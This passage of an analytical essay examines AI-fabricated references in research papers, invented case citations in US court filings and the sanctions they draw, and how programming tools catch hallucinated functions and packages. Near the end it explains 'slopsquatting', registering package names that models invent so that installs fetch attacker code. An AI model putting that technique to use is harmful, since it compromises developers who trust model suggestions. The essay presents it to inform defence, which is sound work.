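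Some of these errors have nothing to do with AI. Xu and colleagues found untraceable or badly wrong references in 604 of the 56,381 papers they examined (1.07%). The rate averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. If ordinary errors continued at the old rate, they would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. The increase is harder to explain without AI. At the conferences Sakai and colleagues studied, the share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and the rate Topaz and colleagues measured increased more than twelvefold between 2023 and the end of 2025.

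### A few bad papers or many slightly bad ones

Most papers with fabricated references contain only one or two. This was true of 91% of the affected papers in Topaz and colleagues' audit and 92% of those at NeurIPS. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on arXiv, where the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Editors therefore can't catch most of the fakes by concentrating on a few careless authors.

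Zhao and colleagues conclude that a "few bad apples" cannot explain the data. They are right that the problem is spread across many papers, but a small share of those papers contains a disproportionate share of the fabricated references. At NeurIPS, four papers had between 4 and 13 fakes each, so they must have contained at least 25 of the 100 fakes. In Topaz and colleagues' audit, 246 papers, about 9% of those affected, had three or more fakes each and must have contained between 18% and 37% of the total. One 2025 paper on urinary surgery had 18 fakes among its 30 references, each fitted to the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists.

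Heavily affected papers may account for even more of the fabricated references on SSRN, where the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 2.0 percentage points. If these papers have reference lists of normal length, they could contain most of SSRN's fabricated references.

Some of the heavily affected papers may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. Topaz and colleagues found the same two co-authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. An author who buys a paper or knowingly pads a reference list already knows that references are fake, so these cases have little to do with failing to check.

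Spot checks work well only on papers with many fake references. Suppose a reviewer looks up five of a paper's 40 references, chosen at random. If 13 are fake, as in the worst NeurIPS paper, the reviewer has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only one is fake, the chance is 12.5%, and four reviewers who each choose five independently have a 41% chance together. A typical affected paper would therefore usually get through even if every reviewer did some checking.

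### Do large teams check less?

Zhao and colleagues found substantially higher rates of fabricated references in papers by single authors and small teams than in papers by larger teams, and the rate fell sharply as team size grew. People often do less when they share a task because each expects someone else to do it, but if this explained why authors miss fabricated references, papers with more authors should contain more of them.

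Individuals in large teams may still take less care. Suppose a single author has a 10% chance of noticing a particular fake. Five equally attentive co-authors would have a 41% chance between them. They would do worse than the single author only if each person's chance fell below about 2%. Each author could therefore become much less careful as teams grow without cancelling the benefit of having more readers.

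Large teams are also more likely to include somebody who knows the literature, and they may rely less on AI to find references. A better test would compare the same authors writing alone and in teams, with similar use of AI. For now, the evidence counts against shared responsibility among co-authors as the main cause.

Researchers agree almost unanimously that authors are responsible for checking references. But a reviewer who assumes the authors have done this has no reason to check again, and an author who expects reviewers to catch mistakes may take less care. In Xu and colleagues' survey, though, 74.5% of respondents considered peer review ineffective at catching citation errors, so few authors can be relying on it.

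### Do experts recognise false references?

An expert may notice a fabricated reference without looking it up, because they know the important papers on the subject and have never heard of this one. A newcomer expects to see unfamiliar titles. If this familiarity helps catch fabricated references, authors with less experience should let more of them through.

Zhao and colleagues counted how many papers each last-named author, often the senior member of a team, had published by the end of 2022. Compared with authors of other papers from the same field and period, last authors of papers with fabricated references had 62% fewer publications on arXiv and bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. The team found similar patterns for other author positions.

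Experience could also matter because newer researchers use AI more, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Their data offer some support for this. By 2025, researchers with affected papers had largely caught up with the comparison group in number of publications, perhaps because AI helped them write faster. An author who takes twice as many references from a chatbot will probably publish more fakes, even with the same ability to spot them. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare experienced and inexperienced authors who rely on AI equally.

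Evidence about reviewers also fits the idea that expertise helps. Among papers at EMNLP 2025, Sakai and colleagues found higher shares of affected papers in several research areas that the conference had just added, such as AI agents and the efficiency of language models. They suggest that organisers struggled to find qualified reviewers for these areas. But the shares may also be higher because authors in new areas use AI more or are newer to research.

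Even experts would find many fabricated references hard to recognise, because models tend to invent recent papers. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references, the share that were invented rose from 27.6% for papers dated 2000 to 98.8% for papers dated 2025. Experts can't know every paper from last year, even if they know every important one from 2000. Real authors named in fabricated references also tend to be prominent. Zhao and colleagues found that these authors had published 69% more papers than those named in comparable genuine references. A reader who recognises a prolific author's name may assume they missed one of that person's papers.

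This also helps explain the NeurIPS cases, which Ansari finds especially worrying because the authors and reviewers are experts on AI. Reviewers who understand language models know that some references may be fake, but they have to know the papers on that particular topic or look them up to recognise which ones.

### Copying references before AI

Long before chatbots existed, authors were citing papers they had not read. *Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) estimated how often this happened by studying misprints in citations. Two authors are very unlikely to make the same typing error in a page number by chance, so a repeated misprint suggests that one author copied the reference from another paper.

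Their main example was a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. At least 151 authors had therefore repeated somebody else's error. If the other 45 all read the paper, the share of readers among those who misprinted the reference is

$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 23\%$$

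where D is the number of different misprints and T is the total number. This is an upper limit, because some of the 45 may have copied the reference too and made a new error in the process.

To allow for this, Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled how misprints spread. In the model, each new author finds the reference in an existing paper. With probability R the author consults the original, and otherwise copies the reference along with any misprint. Either way, there is a small chance of adding a new one. After many citations, the model gives

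$$R = \frac{D}{T} \times \frac{N - T}{N - D}$$

where N is the total number of citations. With N at 4,300, R is 22%. A version that also takes into account how the share of misprints builds up over time gives 17%. They conclude that only about 20% of the people who cited the paper had read it.

The 20% estimate depends on treating everyone who copied a reference as a non-reader, but some people read a paper and then copy the reference from elsewhere for convenience. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that this was rare when copying a reference took as much typing as writing a new one, and they count anyone who consulted a trusted database as a reader. Authors may also be less likely to read a classic paper than an obscure one, because they already know what it says. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, their follow-up, mentions an earlier study in which only 23% of papers citing a well-known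 book repeated an error in it. They reply that this figure misses authors who copied the reference from a third source. The 20% estimate is therefore very uncertain, but the repeated misprints show that copying was common.

Researchers still copy incorrect references. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers at three AI conferences that cite *AugMix*, a real paper on image recognition, under the same wrong title. They traced the error to its likely source, the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website where many AI conferences publish their papers. Google Scholar lists 220 citations under the wrong title.

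A copied misprint usually does little harm, because a reader can still find the real paper from the authors and the rest of the title, but when a fabricated reference is copied there is no paper to find. One of the fabricated NeurIPS references, a supposed 2022 paper on depth estimation called "Neuralrgb-d", had already appeared in the first version of a preprint by another group, which later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the false reference from the preprint and reproduced it. It is at least as likely that the NeurIPS authors, or a tool they used, copied it from the preprint's reference list.

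### How a fake gets its own record

Google Scholar creates stub records for references it can't match to a document, so a fabricated reference can get a record as soon as one published paper cites it. Another author who searches for the title sees the record and the number of papers citing it. That author can then press "Cite" and paste the formatted entry into a new paper, which adds one to the count.

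Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang, as a paper from ACL 2024. The conference published no such paper, and the team found nothing with a similar title, yet at least two papers cite it. An author who cited it after finding it on Google Scholar would have made some check that it existed, and might never have used AI.

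Zhao and colleagues measured how often references that match no real publication already appear on Google Scholar as citations in other papers, and found a steep rise since 2024 in all four collections. Some of these records did not begin with a chatbot. Xu and colleagues traced one reference in a 2024 security paper to a supposed 2018 journal article that exists only as a Google Scholar citation record. Its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal, and the same group of researchers has been citing it. Xu and colleagues suggest it may refer to an internal document that outsiders can't see.

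Citation records also make audits less reliable. Topaz and colleagues classified a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of their databases, including Google Scholar. Unless they excluded records that contain only a citation, their audit would have missed any fake that already had such a record. Sakai and colleagues warn that automated research tools that take references from the same databases could spread such fakes further.

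Sakai and colleagues recommend taking references directly from arXiv or the ACL Anthology, the archive of their field's conference papers. Repeated citation in other papers does not give "Distraction-based attack prompts" an entry in the Anthology.

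## Why lawyers and litigants file invented cases despite sanctions

Lawyers are personally responsible for the citations they file, whereas a researcher who publishes a fabricated reference will probably never hear about it. A judge can fine a lawyer who files a fabricated citation, remove them from the case or ask the state bar to investigate. Courts are therefore a good place to see whether a personal duty and a penalty are enough to make people check.

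### The duty to verify

In US federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A person who signs or files a document certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. The rule applies to both lawyers and self-represented ("pro se") litigants.

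*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, shows how strict a lawyer's duty under Rule 11 is. Five lawyers signed briefs containing false citations. Only one had used ChatGPT, but the judge found all five in breach because none had verified the citations. Good faith was no defence, because the test is whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document, and a signer can't pass the duty to a colleague. The judge did not object to using AI for research, but the lawyers had to confirm that the cases existed and supported the argument.

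A Rule 11 penalty may be no harsher than deterrence requires. Judges also have an "inherent power" to punish abuse of the court's process, but usually only if the lawyer acted in bad faith. A lawyer who has already admitted not checking the cases can therefore still gain by presenting the failure as an innocent mistake.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, collects decisions about invented material in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* reported that the database held 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison suspected that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In May 2025, when the database had 116 cases, Willison (2025) called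 that assumption naive.

A case enters the database when a court or tribunal finds or implies that a party relied on material that an AI invented. Charlotin leaves out allegations, with a few exceptions, but includes decisions that ended in a warning. The database misses fakes that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, an entry from January 2026, the court did not establish whether the brief contained any fakes, but Charlotin's own checking program found at least two.

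Whether a court writes about a fake also depends on luck. In *Lexos*, the opposing lawyers exposed the false citations soon after the July 2025 filing, but the judge didn't learn of them until reading the papers several months later. If the parties had settled before then, there would probably have been no order and no entry in the database.

The total also rises when Charlotin finds older decisions. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated the total at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. By October 2026, the database had 939 from before 2026, so about a quarter of them had been missing at the end of 2025. Other collections are smaller. In June 2026, according to UNC Law Library, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had flagged 889 for invented citations and Westlaw had flagged 797.

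Even a complete list would not show how often people file fakes. The number of reported cases depends on three quantities:

$$\text{reported cases} = N \times s \times r$$

The number of reported cases depends on how many filings are prepared with AI, what share of those contain a fabrication, and what share of the fabrications a court discovers and writes about. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, counted the US entries involving lawyers and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 460, 2.2 times the 2025 figure. If AI use and the chance of discovery each rose by half, reported cases would grow by about that much even if lawyers checked as carefully as before. If AI use doubled and the chance of discovery rose by half, the same growth would mean that the share of AI-prepared filings containing a fabrication fell by about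 a quarter.

### Which lawyers get caught

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford (October 2025), analysed 114 US cases from the database in which the filing came from a lawyer's office. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer responsible for the filing represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

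These figures describe who got caught, and we can't turn them into risks without knowing how many filings each kind of firm makes with AI. If small firms made 90% of those filings, a small firm's filing would be no more likely than a large firm's to appear in the sample. If they made half, it would be nine times as likely. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so much of the 90% may reflect that. Counted by firm, the largest firms were more likely than small ones to appear. The sample included two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, and the United States has only a few dozen that big.

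Small firms could still be more careless, because they have fewer people to check a draft and less money for research tools. They could also be easier to catch, because a solo lawyer suing a company often faces a larger firm with staff who look up every citation.

The finding about tools has the same weakness. Some version of ChatGPT appeared in 18 of the 34 cases with a named tool, but ChatGPT is probably also the chatbot lawyers use most. The other 80 cases had no named tool. In Vaquill AI's larger count from October 2026, 117 lawyer entries had a named tool. About 57 of them involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers.

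Training and resources don't always keep AI errors out of court filings. In January 2026, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, a prominent Delaware firm, filed a brief with AI-generated errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and that over 200 people at the firm had received training on AI, which was also covered by a written policy. The lawyer had to pay a $2,500 fine, but the judge did not penalise the firm.

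### What the lawyers said

A judge who suspects a fake citation usually issues an order to show cause, which requires the lawyers to explain why the court should not punish them. Their answers are the main evidence about motives. A particularly detailed set comes from *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees had cited invented cases, and Judge Sharion Aycock found six such cases in three briefs. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer drafted the briefs, and a "local counsel", a lawyer admitted in Mississippi, also signed them.

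| Lawyer | Role | Explanation | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Drafted the plaintiff's brief with AI | Did not know that AI could invent cases | $2,500 |
| Ridgeway | Plaintiff's local counsel | Discussed the drafts but did not review the citations | $1,000 |
| Williams | Drafted the city's briefs with AI research | Relied on software built for her firm | $3,500 |
| McClinton | City's local counsel | Let Williams add his signature to briefs he had not read | $1,000 |

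Liu and colleagues point to three orders and filings in which lawyers cited **lack of time**, including *Lexos*. Sandeep Seth, the lawyer who used ChatGPT in that case, had practised for over thirty years. He declared that his mother and aunt were in hospital when he wrote the brief (both later died), and that he turned to ChatGPT "as a shortcut". He had meant to check the citations before filing, but either thought he already had or was too distracted.

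Seth faced real hardship, but checking his citations would not have taken long. His brief relied on eleven problematic authorities, and looking them all up would have taken about 20 minutes, at two minutes each. He wrote his first draft nine days before the deadline, and the judge noted that he could have asked for an extension or for help from his colleagues. The lookup would have exposed one wrong citation and one invented case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, whose docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that the same judge had handled. The other nine authorities were real decisions that the brief misquoted or misdescribed, so he would have had to open them to find the errors. But two failures out of eleven should have prompted him to do that.

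Some fabrications take longer to expose because no public register lists them. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A lawyer must check testimony against the trial record, but an appeal requires that record anyway, and a client convicted of murder has a great deal to lose.

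Ignorance may explain Kathleen Wilson's first filing of invented cases, but it can't explain her later ones. At a hearing on 20 January 2026, Wilson, who had used her drafting program for about six months, said she did not know what a hallucinated case was. Judge Aycock did not believe her, citing a federal appeals court's ruling that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse. Wilson's later conduct is better evidence than either her word or the judge's disbelief. On 16 and 18 March, she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes, and she again admitted that she had not verified the AI's work.

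Kathryn Williams couldn't claim to be unaware of the risk. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify the software's output, and most of the professional training she attended in 2025 had covered AI. Lawyers in the first cases, in 2023, could make that claim much more plausibly.

Some lawyers file invented cases because they trust the legal research product that supplied them. In January 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania sanctioned a lawyer $4,000 for eight fake citations. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) traces them to one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". This trust is more understandable than trust in a chatbot, because lawyers have long been able to assume that a case in a legal database exists, and publishers now sell AI assistants under the same brands as those databases. In *Farris*, an April 2026 decision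 quoted by Vaquill AI, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

Judges sometimes accept the excuse. Charlotin lists *Gharavi v. Google*, in which a declaration cited a nonexistent criminal case and the court attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law. The judge refused to impose sanctions because the mistake was neither reckless nor in bad faith. Williams's version was much weaker. She first told Aycock that her software covered the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock expressed concern, Williams said the software covered the region.

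**Delegation** is the most common explanation given by lawyers who signed a brief but did not write it. When several lawyers sign a brief, each of them should check it.

### Five signatures and no check

The five *Lexos* lawyers gave their accounts in sworn declarations attached to Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026). Seth drafted the false passages. Two senior lawyers at another firm never opened the briefs, and one was abroad on holiday. A junior lawyer at that firm made small corrections, but nobody expected him to question the work of a colleague with thirty years' experience. The firm banned AI in court filings, but the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere.

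The fifth was David Cooper, the local counsel in Kansas. He received the drafts on the day they were due and read them in full, but he didn't look up any citations because none caught his attention. In an earlier draft, he had noticed an incomplete citation, found the case and corrected it. Checking only the citations that look wrong can catch visible slips like that one, but it misses most invented citations because they rarely look wrong.

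The team had given the whole job of checking to Seth, and the other four lawyers relied on him to do it. LoDuca relied on Schwartz in the same way in *Mata*. If each of the five lawyers had independently had even a 50% chance of checking, at least one would have done so 97% of the time. But sanctions orders cover only the teams that failed. We can't tell from them how often a second signer catches a fake before filing, so they don't show that co-signing makes checks less likely overall.

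Courts disagree about how much to blame local counsel. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but not the local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Judge Aycock fined both local lawyers $1,000, removed them from the case and warned against acting as a "rubberstamp". Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports that an Oregon judge ordered a local lawyer to pay 15% of $94,704 in costs and fees, about $14,200, because he had not participated meaningfully.

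The opposing lawyers caught the fake cases in *Lexos* and *Mata*, but not in *Withers*. There, the plaintiff's lawyers responded to a brief that cited an invented Mississippi decision, apparently without noticing it was fake. Their response, which Wilson had drafted with AI, cited two more invented decisions. Aycock found the fakes herself. A lawyer who uses AI to respond to a brief may never open the cases the brief cites, and the court then loses a check by the person with the most reason to look for errors.

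### How far to believe the excuses

Lawyers give these explanations when their income and licence are at stake, so they have good reason to choose the ones that reduce the penalty. Ignorance, grief and reliance on a colleague all suggest that the lawyer did not act in bad faith. A lawyer is unlikely to tell a judge that checking seemed like too much trouble for such a small risk, even if that was the reason. Some lawyers may therefore skip the check because they expect to get away with it, even if none of them say so.

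Some excuses are false. In *People v. Crabill*, a 2023 Colorado disciplinary case, a lawyer found the problem before a hearing, did not tell the court and falsely blamed a legal intern. Williams tried to avoid attending her hearing in person by citing a conflicting court date, but the other court had postponed it two days before Aycock scheduled the hearing.

Admissions that make a lawyer look worse are more credible. McClinton had nothing obvious to gain by saying he had let Williams sign for him on briefs he had not read. Williams's account of her firm's policy led directly to a finding of bad faith. Dates in the court record, such as those of Wilson's later filings, are also useful evidence.

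Even a lawyer's truthful explanation may not identify the cause. Many lawyers are short of time, trust their research tools and divide up work with colleagues, and most of them never appear in a sanctions order. Testing whether deadlines lead to invented citations would require comparing lawyers who are short of time with others who used the same tools under less pressure. The orders do establish that many of the sanctioned lawyers never looked up the cases they cited.

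### Litigants without a lawyer

Self-represented litigants account for 885 (59%) of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill AI counted. Pfefferkorn left 160 such cases out of her analysis and calls it a scandal that AI tools have let down so many people who cannot afford a lawyer.

Rule 11 also covers litigants who represent themselves, but most of what lawyers fear from it doesn't apply to them. They have no licence to lose and no reputation with the judge to protect, and many will only ever bring one case. Liu and colleagues note that these litigants often don't know AI can invent cases. Some may also not know how to read a citation, so even a free lookup takes them longer than it takes a lawyer.

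Courts usually treat self-represented litigants gently. In the version of Charlotin's database from late January 2026, the 25 most recent US entries for such litigants included 16 that ended in a warning and only two in which the litigant had to pay, in one case $500. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court rules on AI, describes a court that spared a self-represented plaintiff but ordered them to certify any future AI use, warning that "this leniency will not continue" if they failed to comply.

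Leniency seems fair to people who did not know the risk, but it also means the growth in these cases is weak evidence about whether harsh penalties work. A first-time litigant is unlikely to have heard of other people's fines. Warning litigants before they file would probably help more, though some might ignore it. In Morris James's account of *An v. Archblock, Inc.* (2025), a self-represented litigant admitted drafting a motion with AI and wrongly told a Delaware judge that he had confirmed all the citations.

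### What the penalties deter

Penalties for lawyers vary widely. In one class action, a magistrate judge fined a lawyer $250 and, more seriously, found the lawyer unfit to represent the class, which delayed the settlement, according to Duane Morris's *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026). The largest penalty for a US lawyer in Vaquill AI's count comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the Oregon case with the negligent local counsel. The briefs in that case, a family dispute over a winery, contained more than 20 fake citations and quotations. The $15,500 penalty and the costs together came to $110,204, and the judge dismissed the case.

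Courts can also suspend or ban lawyers. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes the decision as precedential. Aycock barred Wilson and Williams from practising in her district for two years. For most lawyers, either penalty would cost far more than the usual fines.

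Most lawyers in the database faced nothing so severe. Only 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries record a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and only 116 record a professional sanction. The records are incomplete, so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher. In the earlier example, checking 30 citations costs the lawyer $300. At a 1% error rate, a $3,000 fine alone would justify that expense only if the chance of being fined for filing invented citations were above 38%. At the 6.57% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, the chance would have to be above about 11%. Embarrassment and lost clients make getting caught worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

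The size of the penalty also depends heavily on what the lawyer does after getting caught. The Oregon judge in *Couvrette* found that the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that rested on them, and called this a cover-up. In another Oregon case, described in NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a firm that had cited two fake cases promptly admitted it and took steps that satisfied the court. Judges in several other cases have written that honesty would have reduced the penalty.

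This policy gives lawyers a strong reason to confess, which removes false law from the record sooner. But it also gives them less reason to check their citations before filing, because they can expect leniency if they apologize quickly. The incentive doesn't guarantee an honest correction either. After the opposing side exposed false quotations in the Richards, Layton & Finger brief, the lawyer filed a correction that, according to Brinsa, removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

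Some judges have concluded that small penalties don't work. Liu and colleagues quote a 2025 order from Indiana finding that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Judges can see that people keep filing invented cases, but they mostly see the lawyers whom earlier sanctions failed to deter, not those who avoided filing a fake because they had read about *Mata*.

Repeat offenders are only limited evidence that sanctions fail, because a lawyer may file more invented cases before any court imposes a penalty. Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, four of them twice and one in four cases within 30 days. Together they account for about a tenth of the cases. The lawyer with four cases may have filed all the briefs before any court reacted. Wilson made her later filings after apologising to a federal judge in person but before Aycock punished her, so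 they show that exposure and the threat of sanctions did not change one lawyer's behaviour. To measure how well penalties work on the people who receive them, a researcher would need to follow all sanctioned lawyers and count how many file invented cases again.

### The case that sanctions work

The database is also consistent with most lawyers checking their citations. Its 587 entries over more than three years are few compared with the more than 1.3 million lawyers in the United States, even though many of those lawyers never go to court. Pfefferkorn and Charlotin can only count failures, which make news in a way that ordinary accurate briefs don't.

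The models' error rates strengthen this argument. If a lawyer copied 30 citations from GPT-5.1 into a brief and each had an independent 6.57% chance of being fake, the brief would have an 87% chance of containing at least one fake. If lawyers filed 100,000 such briefs in a year without checking them, about 87,000 would contain a fake. Only 361 lawyer entries were recorded for 2026 by mid-October, so courts would have to be missing or ignoring more than 99% of those briefs. Courts probably miss many, but opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for fakes. It is more likely that most lawyers who use AI for research remove the fakes before filing, use better tools, or take far fewer than 30 citations from a model.

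That still doesn't show that sanctions are the reason. Lawyers looked up cases long before chatbots existed, because they needed to know what the decisions held and whether later courts had overruled them, and many would presumably do so without the threat of sanctions. Growth in lawyer entries slowed from almost fifteenfold in 2025 to a little over twofold in 2026. That could mean sanctions are starting to work, but we would expect growth to slow in any count that started as low as 14.

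Separating these explanations requires a comparison group. A researcher could draw random samples of briefs from courts that punish fakes heavily and from similar courts that mostly issue warnings, then check every citation, which would also count fabrications no judge had noticed. Comparing each court's briefs before and after its first well-publicised sanction would help rule out existing differences between the courts.

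## How software catches invented names, and where it does not

A lawyer has to decide to look up a case, but a programmer who runs code containing an invented function usually gets an error message without deciding to check, because programming tools look up names as part of their ordinary work. These default checks catch most invented function names before anyone relies on the code, but they do much less about invented packages, faulty documentation and real functions that do the wrong thing, because nobody built them for that.

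### One invented function, from editor to user

Suppose a model writes a program that calls a nonexistent function. In a compiled language such as Java, the compiler has to match every function call to a definition before it can produce a program that runs. When it finds no definition, it reports "cannot find symbol" and stops.

Python has no such step. It checks a file's grammar when it loads the file, but it looks up a name like `json.parse` only when it runs the line that uses it. If the name doesn't exist, the program stops with an error. A team can catch the error earlier with a type checker, which reads code without running it and works out what kind of object each name refers to.

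| Stage | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Underlines the name | Underlines the name if type checking is on and the tool can work out the object's type |
| Type checker | Part of the compiler | A separate program that the team has to adopt |
| Compiler | Stops with an error | Checks only the grammar |
| Test | The code never gets this far | Fails if a test runs that line |
| Use | The code never gets this far | Fails when a user's action reaches that line |

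An invented name in Python can therefore go unnoticed in any line that nobody has run. Suppose a program calls an invented function only when it handles a damaged order, and one order in 1,000 is damaged. A test with 200 randomly chosen orders has only an 18% chance of running that call.

An invented name can go unnoticed even when the line containing it runs. Programmers often tell Python to catch any error in a risky step and carry on, which also hides the error from a missing function. Some functions accept arguments with any name and ignore the ones they don't use, so an invented option does nothing and produces no message. Many programs also ignore unknown settings in a configuration file. Compilers miss some invented names too, because they skip code that the build settings exclude and can't check a function name that the program puts together as text while it runs.

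Documentation gets the least checking, because no tool runs it by default. In July 2025, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, was following the instructions for a database library called MikroORM. One step was to run a package named `mikro-orm-esm`, which the npm registry didn't have. Eriksen points out in *npx Confusion* that anyone could have registered that name. A project can make this mistake without AI, by never publishing a package that its instructions mention.

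### What type checkers miss

A checker can easily detect an invented class or constant by looking for it in the library's documentation. It is harder to detect an invented method, such as the one in *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), which describes a model calling a nonexistent method while updating old Android audio code. To find the error, a checker has to trace the variable back through the code to work out what type of object it is, and then look for the method in the documentation for that type.

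In Python, this tracing often fails. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested the type checkers Mypy and Pyright on code that six models wrote for three sets of tasks. The tools flagged between 14% and 85% of the samples that failed because of an invented or misused library feature, depending on the model and the tasks.

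The team then went through 600 of these failures by hand. On the data science tasks, the tools had flagged 57% of them, but only 38% for the right reason. The team estimated that even an ideal tool of this kind could catch at most 77% of the failures on those tasks, and 48.5% on the hardest set. One obstacle is that averaging one column of a data table produces a different type of object from averaging two, so a checker that can't determine how many columns the code selects can't determine which type will result.

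These ceilings are probably too pessimistic for plain invented names. The team also counted wrong data types as hallucinations, and about a third of the failures in two of the three sets came from unclear task descriptions. Mypy did best on the simplest cases, which were missing modules and failed imports. Most of the models were also old or small, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 2B.

A tool can also apply the check while the model is writing. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes a method for blocking any continuation that would break the type rules of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The method reduced compiler errors by 75.3% on one benchmark and 52.1% on another.

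Most of the errors that get past these checks are in code where every name is real. *CodeTD* (2026) estimates that about 78% of the incorrect code from modern models contains logical errors, meaning that it runs but doesn't do what the prompt asked. This is like citing a real case that doesn't support the argument. A test can catch such an error only if somebody has worked out the right answer and written a test for it.

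### Why installing a package proves little

If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the install command fails with a 404 error and the developer finds out at once. That default check works only until somebody registers the name. The same command then installs whatever that person uploaded.

Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, whereas nobody can add a fabricated court case to the Federal Reporter. Neither registry reviews first uploads, so a successful install proves only that someone has registered the name. Installing a package to check whether it is real is also dangerous, because the package can run its own code during installation.

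Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, coined the term "slopsquatting" for registering package names that models invent, according to Help Net Security's *Package hallucination*. The attacker doesn't need to contact the victim or tamper with the model. A bad package can also spread through other packages that depend on it and install it automatically.

In Python, the name used in code can differ from the package's name in the registry. A program that uses the image library OpenCV contains the line `import cv2`, but the package is called `opencv-python`. A developer who sees an error about a missing `cv2` may try to install a package with that name. An automatic checker that doesn't account for such differences will report errors in correct code.

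### How often models invent packages

The standard baseline is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security 2025). The team had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Only about 7% of the output contained an install command, so the team also asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones the task would require. It then compared the package names with complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

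On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. These are minimum figures, because an invented name that somebody had already registered counted as real.

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether invented names recur by taking 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and running each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Recurring names are more dangerous, since a name that appears once is unlikely to reach a second user, but they are also easier for a registry to block in advance.

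Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The best rate was no better than GPT-4 Turbo's two years earlier. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is rough, because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines instead of asking the models to list them. The test is also weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

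All five models invented the same 104 names, and more than half differ by one character from the name of a real package. Such names are hard to notice, but a registry can block some of them. PyPI told Churilov that its rules already blocked all but 41 of the more than 100 Python names on an earlier version of the list.

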